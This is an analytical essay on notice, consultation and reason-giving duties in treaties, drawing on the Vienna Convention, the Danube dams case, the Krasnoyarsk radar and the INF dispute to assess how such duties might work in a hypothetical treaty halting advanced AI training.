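# Notice, consultation and reason-giving duties for unilateral decisions under treaties, from arms control to AI halts

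## Procedural duties between self-judgment and outside decision

Many treaties leave each party to judge for itself whether another party has broken the rules, or whether an emergency excuses its own departure from them. Some of these treaties require a state to notify the others, consult them, wait for a fixed time or give its reasons before it acts on its own judgement. These procedural duties leave the decision to the state. They occur in arms control, trade, public health and the law on the use of force, and drafters of proposed international limits on AI have started to copy them. Several decades of practice offer evidence on whether the duties change states' actions or only their correspondence, but the question remains open.

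In a hypothetical AI treaty, two states agree to stop training more capable models once any model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability trigger. The trigger might be the ability to complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a month. The treaty provides no judge to decide whether a model has reached it. A year later, the first state announces that a company in the second has such a model and that training must stop. The second state replies that the model falls short. The first state's announcement is a determination, meaning a finding that a fact with consequences under the treaty exists. It is also a halt claim, because the first state asserts both that the trigger has been crossed and that a halt is due.

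The halt claim may be false, because analysts misread test results or relied on an old intelligence report, or because the claimant trails in the race and would gain from a rival's pause. The claimant may also move too soon to an enforcement action, a measure to make the other state stop, which can range from sanctions to sabotage or force. Enforcement can be premature even when the claim is true. The rival may have crossed the trigger on Monday and been willing to stop by Friday, but sabotage on Wednesday wrecks the treaty. A false claim without enforcement wastes some training time and reduces trust. A duty to show evidence mainly guards against false claims, while a waiting period mainly guards against premature enforcement. When the claim is true, both may allow training to continue while the procedure runs.

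### From self-judging clauses to delegated authority

Self-judging clauses, at one end of the range, leave a determination to the state that relies on them. *If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese 2009) describes the usual wording, which lets a state depart from an obligation "if the state considers" that performing it would harm its security or other essential interests. The paper compares such clauses to a safety valve. A government can accept a binding obligation because it keeps a way out for rare cases, but it may later use that way out more freely than its partners expected. A few clauses go further. *Self Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement* (Schill 2011) cites an agreement between India and Singapore under which no arbitral tribunal may review the merits of a party's decision on security grounds.

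The opposite arrangement is delegated authority, in which a court, council or technical body decides for the parties. The World Trade Organization comes close to this. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of lawyers that drafts codes of international law, pointed out that a WTO member needs authorization before it retaliates, even against a proven breach.

Procedural duties lie between self-judgment and outside decision, and states can combine them with either. Schill lists a duty to give reasons and a procedural framework among the ways to prevent abuse of self-judging clauses, along with narrow wording, political restrictions and supervision by courts. Schill and Briese argue that a court with jurisdiction can review whether a state used even a self-judging clause in good faith, and that it should do so mainly through procedural checks, without weighing the state's interest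 against that of its partners. On that view, a state that skipped a required notice might lose on that ground, even in a court that would not have questioned its security judgement. Rivals in AI may well have no court with jurisdiction over their disputes, and the duties would then have to work without one.

### The four duties, before and after a measure

A notice duty obliges a state to tell the other parties, or a named body, of a determination or a planned measure. A consultation duty obliges it to discuss a concern with the other side, but not to reach agreement. A waiting period is a fixed time between the notice and when the measure may take effect. A reason-giving duty obliges the state to explain its grounds, in public or to the other parties. Drafters often put several of these into one article, but a state can meet one without meeting another, for example by giving a year's notice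 without reasons or by giving full reasons only after it has acted.

Each duty can also apply on either side of the measure.

| Duty | Before the measure | After the measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The state announces its halt claim or planned sanctions in advance. | The state reports what it has already done. |
| Consultation | The state offers talks while the other side can still comply. | The two sides negotiate over easing or ending the measure. |
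| Waiting period | Nothing takes effect until the period ends. | A temporary measure stands, and the state must wait before it extends or escalates it. |
| Reason-giving | Others receive the grounds in time to contest them. | Others receive the grounds and judge them in hindsight. |

Duties that apply only after a state has acted can restrain the initial act only if the government knows, when it decides, that it will have to account for the decision later. Scholars disagree on whether the need to justify an act restrains states at all. These duties also suit measures that are easy to reverse better than those that are not. A state that explains an export ban a week late can still lift the ban, but explaining the destruction of a data centre does not undo the damage.

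### Notice and waiting under the Vienna Convention

If a halt treaty had no procedure of its own, the default rules on ending or suspending it would be those in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The relevant ground is material breach, which Article 60 defines as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Training past the trigger would presumably qualify. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty, which does not lapse automatically.

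The rules are tighter for treaties with more than two parties. If one party breaches the treaty, the others may end or suspend it by unanimous agreement. A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty in relation to the offender. Any other party may suspend the treaty for itself only if one state's breach of such a treaty radically changes everyone's position. An AI halt, where each state holds back because the others do, looks like a treaty of that kind.

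Articles 65 to 67 then set out what a state must do before it acts on such a ground:

1. It notifies the other parties in writing of its claim, the measure it proposes and its reasons.
2. It waits at least three months after they receive the notice, "except in cases of special urgency".
3. If nobody objects, it may carry out the measure through a formal instrument that it sends to the other parties.
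4. If any party objects, the parties must look for a solution through the peaceful means in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.
5. If they have found none twelve months after the objection, any party to the dispute may start conciliation, which ends in recommendations. A single party can take the matter to the International Court of Justice only where the dispute concerns peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart.

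Under Article 68 the state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect.

An objection constrains the claimant more than the three-month period does. If no party objects, the claimant may proceed when the period ends. An objection requires it to seek an agreement, which can take more than a year, and no court has compulsory jurisdiction over a claim of breach if that search fails. The claimant still has considerable discretion, because Article 65 does not define special urgency or name anyone to decide whether it exists, and a government that fears what a rival's model could do will think its own case urgent. A state that skipped the notice may still invoke its ground by giving notice later, in answer to a party that demands performance or alleges a violation.

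The procedure also covers only grounds that come from the Vienna Convention itself. Most treaties have their own exit clauses, and a state that uses one follows that clause. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) reports that these clauses often require six months' or a year's notice, that most notices do not explain the decision to leave, and that states easily satisfy the few treaties that demand an explanation. In arms control, that demand usually comes with a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state leave when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Article 56 requires at least twelve months' notice when a treaty has no exit clause but its nature or the parties' intentions imply a right to leave.

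### Steps before countermeasures

The Vienna rules cover what a state does to the treaty, while a separate body of law, on countermeasures, covers pressure on the other state. Countermeasures are acts that would ordinarily break an obligation, but that an injured state may take, without force, to induce the wrongdoer to comply. Under Article 52 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the injured state must first call on the other state to meet its obligations. It must also notify that state of any decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. If urgent countermeasures are necessary to preserve its rights, it may skip the notice and the offer, but not the initial demand. It must suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal with binding powers,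 unless the other state fails to take part in good faith.

Article 52 contains no fixed waiting period. The International Law Commission, which drafted the articles, accepted in its commentary that the time between notice and measure may be short, and that the demand and the notification may even go out together. Notice is meant to give the target a chance to respond and reconsider. The Commission justified the urgency exception with the case of a state that withdraws its assets from foreign banks as soon as it learns that a freeze is coming. Notice would then defeat its own purpose, so a temporary freeze may come first. Similarly, a government warned of a measure against one AI training site could copy the model to another before the measure took effect.

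Countermeasures are still not self-judging. A state that takes them on its own assessment "acts at its peril", in the Commission's phrase. If the other state turns out to have done nothing wrong, the state that took countermeasures may itself be responsible for a wrongful act, whatever it believed at the time. Countermeasures must also be proportionate, aim at compliance rather than punishment, and allow normal performance to resume as far as possible.

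Article 52 nevertheless covers only some of the ways a state might enforce a halt. The articles require no notice of retorsion, which is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as an embargo that no agreement forbids. They also do not cover force, which the UN Charter governs. Neither Article 52 nor Article 65 restricts the halt claim itself. A state that only declares that a rival has crossed the trigger has not suspended a treaty or withheld performance, and Article 52 even makes a demand to comply the proper first step. The default rules therefore restrict premature action far more than mistaken claims. Drafters who want to require evidence or a delay before a halt claim would have to write that duty into the treaty.

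### Six days' notice on the Danube

The International Court of Justice considered both bodies of law in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, under a treaty with no termination clause. Hungary came to see the project as an environmental danger, suspended its share of the main works in 1989 and later abandoned it. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia went ahead with Variant C, a plan to dam the river on its own territory and run the system alone.

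Hungary and Czechoslovakia corresponded repeatedly before Hungary gave notice ending the treaty. On 26 February 1992 the Hungarian prime minister wrote that the coming diversion of the river was a serious breach of international law, and that Hungary would have to end the treaty unless work stopped during further enquiries. In March the Hungarian parliament set a deadline of 30 April. On 13 April the Commission of the European Communities offered to chair a committee of independent experts if neither government took steps that would prejudice the outcome. The Czechoslovak prime minister replied that he was still interested in the committee, but he refused to suspend the works and said there was time to reach an agreement before the damming at the end of October. On 19 May Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May.

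The International Court of Justice held that the termination was premature and that the treaty remained in force, mainly because no breach had yet occurred. Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the building works, so they were only preparation, and it broke the treaty when it diverted the river in October 1992. By the same reasoning, a state that builds a data centre large enough for a forbidden training run has not yet broken a ban on the run, unless the ban also covers building the data centre.

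The Court treated Hungary's six days' notice as a supporting point. The Vienna Convention did not apply directly, because both states had ratified it after concluding the 1977 treaty, but they agreed that Articles 65 to 67 generally reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states even without a treaty. The Court set no minimum notice period. It repeated an earlier opinion that the parties should settle the length of notice in each case by consultation and negotiation in good faith. The judgment is therefore weak authority for the view that short notice alone defeats a termination. The Court counted from the formal notice of 19 May. Counting from the letter of 26 February would have made the notice one day short of three months.

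Czechoslovakia had a better claim, but the Court still ruled against the action it took. Hungary was in breach, and Czechoslovakia had met the requirement of a prior demand by asking it many times to resume work. However, Variant C took between 80 and 90 per cent of the Danube's water, essentially for Czechoslovakia's own use, and the Court rejected it as a countermeasure because it was disproportionate to the injury. The Court ruled almost five years after the diversion began. In its press release of the same day, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), it called on Hungary and Slovakia, Czechoslovakia's successor in the dispute, to carry out the treaty with allowance for what had changed since 1989.

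The talks had failed because Hungary insisted on a standstill, a freeze on the disputed activity during the inquiry, while Czechoslovakia was willing to talk but not to stop building. Hungary thought that continued building would prejudice the result. Talks over a training run could easily stall for the same reason, with the accused state offering discussions while the run continues and the claimant treating each day of it as the harm in question.

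### How one could tell that a duty worked

That exchange of notes satisfied much of what a notice or consultation duty could require, and both governments did roughly what they had said they would do. So compliance with a procedure is poor evidence that the procedure mattered. A procedure might matter in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

A procedural duty may delay a measure long enough for circumstances to change. Evidence of this would show that the state was ready to act earlier and that something changed during the delay, for example that the state withdrew its notice or chose a milder measure, or that a rival complied. Helfer describes one case in which the delay changed the outcome and one in which it did not. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, with effect a year later. In February 2017 its High Court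 held the notice unconstitutional, and the government revoked it. President Carter gave notice in December 1978 that the United States was ending its defence treaty with Taiwan. Opponents sued, the Supreme Court dismissed the case two days before the termination date, and the treaty ended on schedule. Both withdrawals had a notice period of about a year, but only in South Africa did a domestic court have the power to stop the withdrawal and use it.

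If a duty brings out facts, the accused state should hand over something it had kept back, perhaps test results or access to a site, and the claimant should revise, drop or confirm its determination in response. In the Danube dispute, the findings came too late to inform Czechoslovakia's decision to divert the river, though they could still help a later court. Czechoslovakia had put Variant C into operation in October 1992, a tripartite fact-finding mission reported on 31 October, and a group of independent experts reported on 23 November.

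Exposure of weak reasons is harder to observe. Evidence would include governments abandoning a ground once they have to write it down, or changing grounds when others question them. The most interesting case is a measure that officials shelve because they can find no presentable reason for it, but this may leave no record outside the archives. Hungary defended its termination before the International Court of Justice on five grounds, from a state of necessity to new norms of environmental law, and the Court accepted none of them. Exposing their weakness required a court with jurisdiction, and the judgment came more than five years after the notice. The clearest sign that a reason-giving duty has no effect would be stock phrases that no one bothers to answer.

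A notice may also lead third states to take positions before the measure takes effect and to cite the stated reasons, for example when they offer mediation or refuse to join in sanctions. The European offer of April 1992 came after Hungary had set its deadline, although the judgment does not establish that the deadline prompted it. Article 65 requires notice only to the other parties, so under a halt treaty between two states, the rest of the world might hear of a halt claim only if one of them published it.

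Each of these traces can have another cause. A government may wait because its sanctions are not ready, and an ally may object to a measure for reasons unrelated to the notice. Settling the matter would require comparing what the state did with what it was prepared to do on the day of its determination, which governments seldom put on record.

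## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Standing Consultative Commission

No court had jurisdiction over the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred each of them from building a nationwide defence against long-range missiles. The treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise a compliance concern but which had no power to rule on it. The commission also covered the Interim Agreement, signed the same day, which froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The two governments settled several disputes there during the 1970s. The dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was much harder to settle. American satellites found the radar in July 1983, and Moscow did not publicly admit that the radar broke the treaty until six years later.

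### How the commission worked

Under Article XIII of the treaty, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the parties would use the commission to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". A government could therefore ask about a puzzling silo without first determining that the other side had broken the treaty. Each side would supply whatever information it thought necessary to reassure the other, but only voluntarily. The commission also worked out procedures for dismantling old weapons. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, told the senators that this work took far more of the commission's time than compliance did.

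The two commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session on reasonable notice. The United States called one in early 1975, when compliance questions first came up, and the Soviet side agreed without difficulty. The commission had one commissioner from each side and no neutral member, so it could decide something only if both sides agreed. Article XIII set no waiting period and no standstill, so either government could continue the disputed activity, or respond to it, while they talked.

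The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim thought privacy made the exchanges candid. He said Soviet officials would tolerate the word "cheating" in a closed room but not "out in the street". His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, pointed out that the rule gave neither commissioner a veto over his government. Moscow objected when Washington published an account of the disputes in February 1978. Senator Edmund Muskie saw a drawback to secrecy. He said the public would more readily believe a specific charge that received no specific answer than a general assurance that all was well.

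In the United States, officials from several agencies reviewed the intelligence before the president decided whether to raise a concern. Graybeal defended the resulting delay, arguing that a government could hurt itself by complaining before it had its facts straight. In 1975, for example, analysts examined signs that the Soviet Union had blinded US satellites with something like a laser. They concluded that large fires along broken gas pipelines were the cause, and the United States never raised the matter, although American newspapers went on to report a Soviet violation. Drafters of a halt treaty would want to catch such false claims before anyone makes them. However, a careful government might have run the same check without a commission.

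### Three concerns from the 1970s

The only Soviet complaint that Graybeal considered legitimate concerned shelters over the silos of Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile. The United States had used small shelters since 1962 to protect construction work from the weather. In 1973 it switched to prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres), which stayed over a silo for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet Union argued that these were deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement forbade, and asked the United States to stop using them. The United States denied any intent to conceal but cut the shelters' size by almost half in early 1977. The Soviet side replied that the smaller shelters still blocked its view, and it raised the issue again in November 1978 in the talks on a second arms treaty, SALT II. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979,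 about four years after the commission first took up compliance questions.

The main American worry was a radar for the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system. In 1973 and 1974 US intelligence saw signs that it was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", and the United States wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was turning the SA-5 into a missile defence. The Soviet Union denied it and said that the treaty allowed such radars to be used for safety and measurement on test ranges. A unilateral American statement of 1972 had made the same exception. The tracking stopped soon after the United States raised the issue.

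The two sides then had to agree on what the phrase meant. In a 1978 agreed statement, the Standing Consultative Commission established that a radar does not fail the test merely because missiles cross its field of view during its normal operation. The parties would bring later doubts about particular radars back to the commission.

In another case the suspicion was mistaken. In 1973 the United States noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. The silos would have violated the Interim Agreement if they were meant for missiles. The Soviet side said they were hardened launch-control posts. American officials kept the question open while they gathered more intelligence, concluded the explanation was true, and closed the discussion in early 1977.

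Much of this record comes from two former heads of the American side of the commission and from a State Department paper of July 1979, when the Carter administration was asking the Senate to approve SALT II. At the time, Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, was accusing the Soviet Union of flagrant and repeated violations. But the other side could observe the radar activity and the shelters for itself, and both stopped. Neither was a major concession. The commission had less success with the SS-19, a Soviet missile larger than the United States had hoped to allow. The Soviet Union had refused to accept a size limit in 1972, so it had broken no obligation, and the two governments moved the question to the SALT II talks.

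### The Krasnoyarsk dispute, 1983 to 1987

Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a State Department memo by Nitze and Timbie from September 1988, explains that large radars were limited because they take longer to build than the other parts of a missile defence, so the limits gave each side years of warning. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced north-east across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions for American delegates in 1988.

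Clouds and the long Siberian night delayed the radar's discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. After the United States found it, General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that it violated the treaty. That account comes from a secret 1984 US report described in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. If it is accurate, the United States had already decided that the radar was a violation when it raised the matter in the commission, whereas in the 1970s it had often raised concerns there as questions.

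The Soviet side answered that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, a purpose for which the treaty allowed large radars anywhere in the country. American analysts compared this explanation with the radar's design and rejected it. The antennas' tilt suited watching the horizon at long range, as early warning requires. The radar could not follow Soviet spacecraft through their current launch and landing phases, and other Soviet radars were better placed to track satellites. It also filled a major gap in the Soviet warning network.

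The public findings became harsher over time. In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a list of seven Soviet arms control violations, which Senate conservatives had demanded. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists that year, John Pike called the radar an isolated case that the two sides could settle by negotiation in several ways. The administration had little faith in the commission. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, argued that it was suited to handling ambiguities, but that the problem was now violations. In *Arms Control Discourse*, a history of the commission, Everard finds that Washington heavily downplayed its role in Reagan's first term and that public charges of cheating made useful talks there even harder.

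The commission's secrecy left allies with little information. On 18 December 1986, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the United States had raised the radar in the commission and how the Soviet Union had replied. The British government answered that the commission's proceedings were confidential but that the United States had received no satisfactory explanation (Hansard, 1986).

Six days later a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in an internal note (hosted by George Washington University) that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI. He added that the Americans had received numerous explanations about space tracking and disputed them. So some officials in Moscow knew by the end of 1986 that the American determination was correct.

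In September 1987 Soviet officials let members of the US Congress tour the unfinished station. Such access was almost unprecedented. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* raised the possibility that the tour was a way to concede a mistake without saying so. Moscow also made a countercharge against a planned American radar at Fylingdales in England.

### The 1988 review and the Soviet admission

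The treaty required a joint review every five years. In July 1988, a month before the third review, Viktor Karpov of the Soviet foreign ministry said his government would dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that he left earlier Soviet demands out of the offer.

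The American delegates went to Geneva with orders to record their position but not negotiate over it. They were to stay out of technical discussions, refuse any trade involving the American radars in Greenland and England, and argue that the commission's second session of 1988 was unnecessary. The 1972 memorandum that founded the commission called for two sessions a year, but the United States maintained that the parties could agree to hold fewer.

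Karpov went further in private. Over lunch with William Burns, the head of the American delegation, he acknowledged that the radar was in the wrong place and offered to remove everything except its space-tracking functions. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a message about the lunch dated 24 August, the day the review opened. The offer fell short of the American demand to demolish both radar buildings and their foundations.

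The review ended on 31 August without a joint statement, so the United States issued its own. The *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) called the radar "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty. Construction had slowed, but the United States said that even a complete freeze would not be enough. It ruled out new agreements on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and said that it would have to consider declaring a material breach, though it never declared one. The Pentagon was leading a study of possible responses, due on 1 November, a week before the presidential election. An official told the Los Angeles Times that a major decision was unlikely so close to the election (*Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*).

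In September 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed a settlement in which the Soviet Union would dismantle whatever was incompatible with the treaty and could put the rest of the site to other uses. Nitze and Timbie took this to mean destroying both antennas and the buildings that held them, though the power supply might stay. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet Union demolished the station before it ever went into service.

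### What settled the dispute

The commission gave Washington a place to repeat its demand for five years without having to choose between dropping it and leaving the treaty. One reading also credits the commission with keeping the treaty alive until Soviet policy changed. The treaty did outlive the dispute, lasting until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving notice in December 2001. But there is little sign that Washington held back because the talks in Geneva were making progress. In its 1988 instructions, Washington saw no need for another session, which suggests the opposite. The delays that officials described to reporters that year came from an unfinished study and an election.

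The other reading is that the commission let a violation stand for six years and that political change under Mikhail Gorbachev ended it. Katayev's note is the best evidence for this. Consultation can clear up a misunderstanding, as it did with the launch-control silos, but by December 1986 the remaining question was what Moscow would want in return for giving up the radar. A Soviet options paper, also hosted by George Washington University, suggested as a last resort that the Soviet Union dismantle the equipment if both sides gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the treaty. Its drafters advised keeping the other American accusations out of a coming summit and leaving them to the commission, which they apparently regarded as a place for matters their leaders did not intend to settle soon. The known steps towards a settlement were Karpov's public offer, his lunch with Burns and the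 talks between foreign ministers.

Gorbachev's arrival was not enough by itself, since more than three years passed between his taking power in March 1985 and the public offer to dismantle the radar. An opinion piece in Asia Times credits Western firmness, and the American refusal to sign new arms agreements did give Moscow a reason to act. But that refusal would have put little pressure on a leadership that did not want such agreements, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the political change. The treaty's fixed review date may also have helped, since Karpov made his two offers in the weeks before the review and on its opening day. However, Reagan and Gorbachev had also met in Moscow shortly before, and the timing of two offers is weak evidence.

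Everard's history supports an objection to the second reading, which is that the commission was not fairly tested because one government had largely stopped using it, and that its record in the 1970s was better. But the remedies in the 1970s were also much easier. Taking a shelter off a silo is a small job, whereas the Soviet Union had to demolish two ten-storey buildings and leave a gap in its warning network. More sessions might have brought an offer sooner, but they would probably have made little difference, since Soviet officials already knew that the radar broke the treaty.

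Washington could tolerate six years of dispute over the radar partly because it never became operational. Satellites could watch the building site, and demolition restored the years of warning that the treaty was meant to provide. A state that suspected a forbidden training run would have no such margin of time. If the commission met twice a year and could not order a standstill, the run could start and finish between two regular sessions.

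## Six years of raising INF Treaty concerns before the 2019 United States withdrawal

The United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing over the Krasnoyarsk radar when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. From 2013 the United States complained to Russia that a new Russian cruise missile broke the ban, and it left the treaty in August 2019 while the missile was still in service. This dispute was harder to settle by talking than the radar dispute, because Russia could move and hide a missile launcher and denied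 for more than four years that the missile existed.

### Rules on range, consultation and exit

Article VII of the treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before its fuel ran out. So a state could not make a long-range cruise missile legal by testing it only over short distances. The range of a new ballistic missile, by contrast, was the longest distance over which its owner had tested it. Under an exception in the same article, a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft could fly any distance from a fixed launcher on land, provided that the launcher was used only for tests and was visibly different from launchers for ground-based missiles.

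Article XIII created the Special Verification Commission. If either party asked, both had to meet there to resolve compliance questions and agree on ways to make the treaty work better. When the United States called a session, Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) noted that the commission had a separate memorandum on its procedures. Unlike the ABM Treaty's commission, it had no regular schedule of meetings. Article XIII also set no deadline for an answer and no standstill.

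Each side's right to inspect the other's missile sites ended on 31 May 2001, after 13 years. According to the United States, Russia started work on the new missile a few years later.

Article XV, the INF Treaty's supreme-interests clause, required a withdrawing party to give six months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision.

### Five expert meetings and more than thirty contacts

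Most of the known dates come from a Congressional Research Service background report for the US Congress, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and a 2018 US State Department fact sheet, *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 2008 | The United States sees Russian activity that raises doubts about compliance. |
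| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to tell members of Congress. |
| May 2013 | Washington first raises the matter with Moscow. |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation. |
| September 2014 | Technical experts from the two countries meet. |
| April 2015 | The experts meet again. |
| November 2016 | The Special Verification Commission meets at American request. |
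| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile, by the American account. |
| Late 2017 | Washington publishes the missile's Russian name, 9M729. |
| December 2017 | The commission meets a second time, again at American request. |
| June 2018 | Experts hold a third meeting outside the commission. |

The United States waited about five years after its first suspicions to complain to Moscow, and another fourteen months to announce publicly that it had found Russia in violation. The treaty did not require either delay.

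American officials often cited more than 30 contacts with Russia since 2013. The U.S. State Department called them "engagements at all levels of the Russian government", and a White House fact sheet later called them meetings. Jon Huntsman, the ambassador in Moscow, said in the U.S. State Department's *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)* (2018) that the missile came up in virtually every high-level meeting. Many of the contacts may therefore have been meetings where the missile was one of many topics. Only five brought technical experts together, two in the commission and three outside it, and the United States convened all five.

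The five meetings are the better measure of how much the two governments consulted about facts, and they were far apart, with nineteen months between the second and third. The United States called the 2016 commission session in October, when press reports said that Russia was building more missiles than a test programme needed. The commission met in mid-November, and Russia put the missile into service the following month. At the December 2017 session, the participants agreed that the treaty still mattered to international security and promised to preserve it. Russia continued to deny that the missile could fly to a forbidden range.

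### The test pattern and the disclosures

The central question in the dispute was whether two sets of flights involved the same missile. Coats explained the American case to the press in November 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. By his account, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which the treaty allowed for a short-range missile. Each test had an innocent explanation, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly to a banned range from a mobile ground launcher. Russia was also developing similar but permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it expected this work to provide cover for the 9M729.

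This may explain part of the five years before the United States complained, because analysts who saw only one kind of test would have had no violation to report. A halt treaty with exemptions could create the same problem. Suppose it allowed large training runs for narrow scientific models and, separately, small runs for general ones. A state might combine the two into a system the treaty forbade, and its rival would have to prove the connection.

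The United States privately gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved, and Russia's own internal designation for the launcher's chassis. It also shared information about the missile's range and how it differed from two other Russian missiles. It said very little in public. The 2014 finding did not describe the missile or the evidence, and the missile's name became public only in late 2017. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) described Coats's statement as the most detailed American account of the violation up to then.

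Coats suggested a reason for this caution when he said that Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. A government that must prove its claim to the accused state may have to expose a source, and the accused state can use the consultation to look for it. But the caution also meant that outsiders had to take the American finding on trust for more than four years.

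Russia withheld more information. It denied that the missile existed until Washington published its name, then said that the missile existed but complied with the treaty. In November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said Russia had told the Americans that the missile was an upgrade for its Iskander-M system. He said Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 kilometres. He also claimed that the two countries had held detailed technical discussions, while Washington complained that Russia had never addressed the substance of its concerns. According to Coats, Russia would not answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher. A single flight of that distance could not prove compliance, because the treaty defined a missile's range as how far it could fly on a full load of fuel.

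Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty in three ways. It said that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors, that the target missiles in American defence tests resembled banned missiles, and that armed drones amounted to ground-launched cruise missiles. The United States replied that it had explained to Russia in detail why all this was legal, and it published part of the explanation. Romania called the site purely defensive. The launcher complaint was the most open to a practical remedy, and arms control experts outside government suggested that the United States could modify the launchers so that they could not fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that some ideas of this kind had come up in the commission but made no progress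 because Russia would not admit a violation.

### Withdrawal first, ultimatum second

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would "terminate" the treaty. He cited the Russian violation and China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover. His national security adviser, John Bolton, took the message to Moscow three days later. The announcement seems to have surprised NATO allies. Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reported that Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, was on his way to Brussels at the end of November to explain a decision Trump had already made.

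On 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance. The delay was a concession to allies. Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018) reports that allies led by Germany pressed Pompeo at a NATO meeting in Brussels to give diplomacy a last chance, and in return agreed to declare Russia in material breach. The White House later attributed the 60-day delay to consultation with Chancellor Angela Merkel and other allies.

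Two days into the period, Huntsman said the United States government was "moving ahead with implementing the President's October 20 decision" and that nobody believed Russia would comply. He rejected the word "ultimatum", citing five years of earlier contacts, but he also said the United States had never before given Russia a deadline.

The American terms also became stricter, or at least clearer. In the same briefing, Thompson said Russia could get rid of the missile or the launcher, or change the missile so that it no longer exceeded the limit. In mid-December a Russian foreign ministry official said Moscow was ready to discuss mutual inspections. When Thompson and Ryabkov met in Geneva for two hours on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach a forbidden range if the United States demonstrated that the launchers in Romania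 could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States rejected the exchange and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, the launchers and their supporting equipment. It had also demanded destruction in 2017, so Thompson's remark about modifying the missile may have been a slip, or an opening that nobody pursued.

Russia held a display anyway on 23 January, for foreign military attachés and the press. It showed the missile's canister and said the 9M729 was slightly longer than a permitted missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away, calling it a public relations event. Their technical objection was sound, since observers can learn little about a missile's range from seeing its canister.

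On 2 February the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations. Russia suspended its own in response. The treaty lapsed on 2 August, more than nine months after Trump's announcement.

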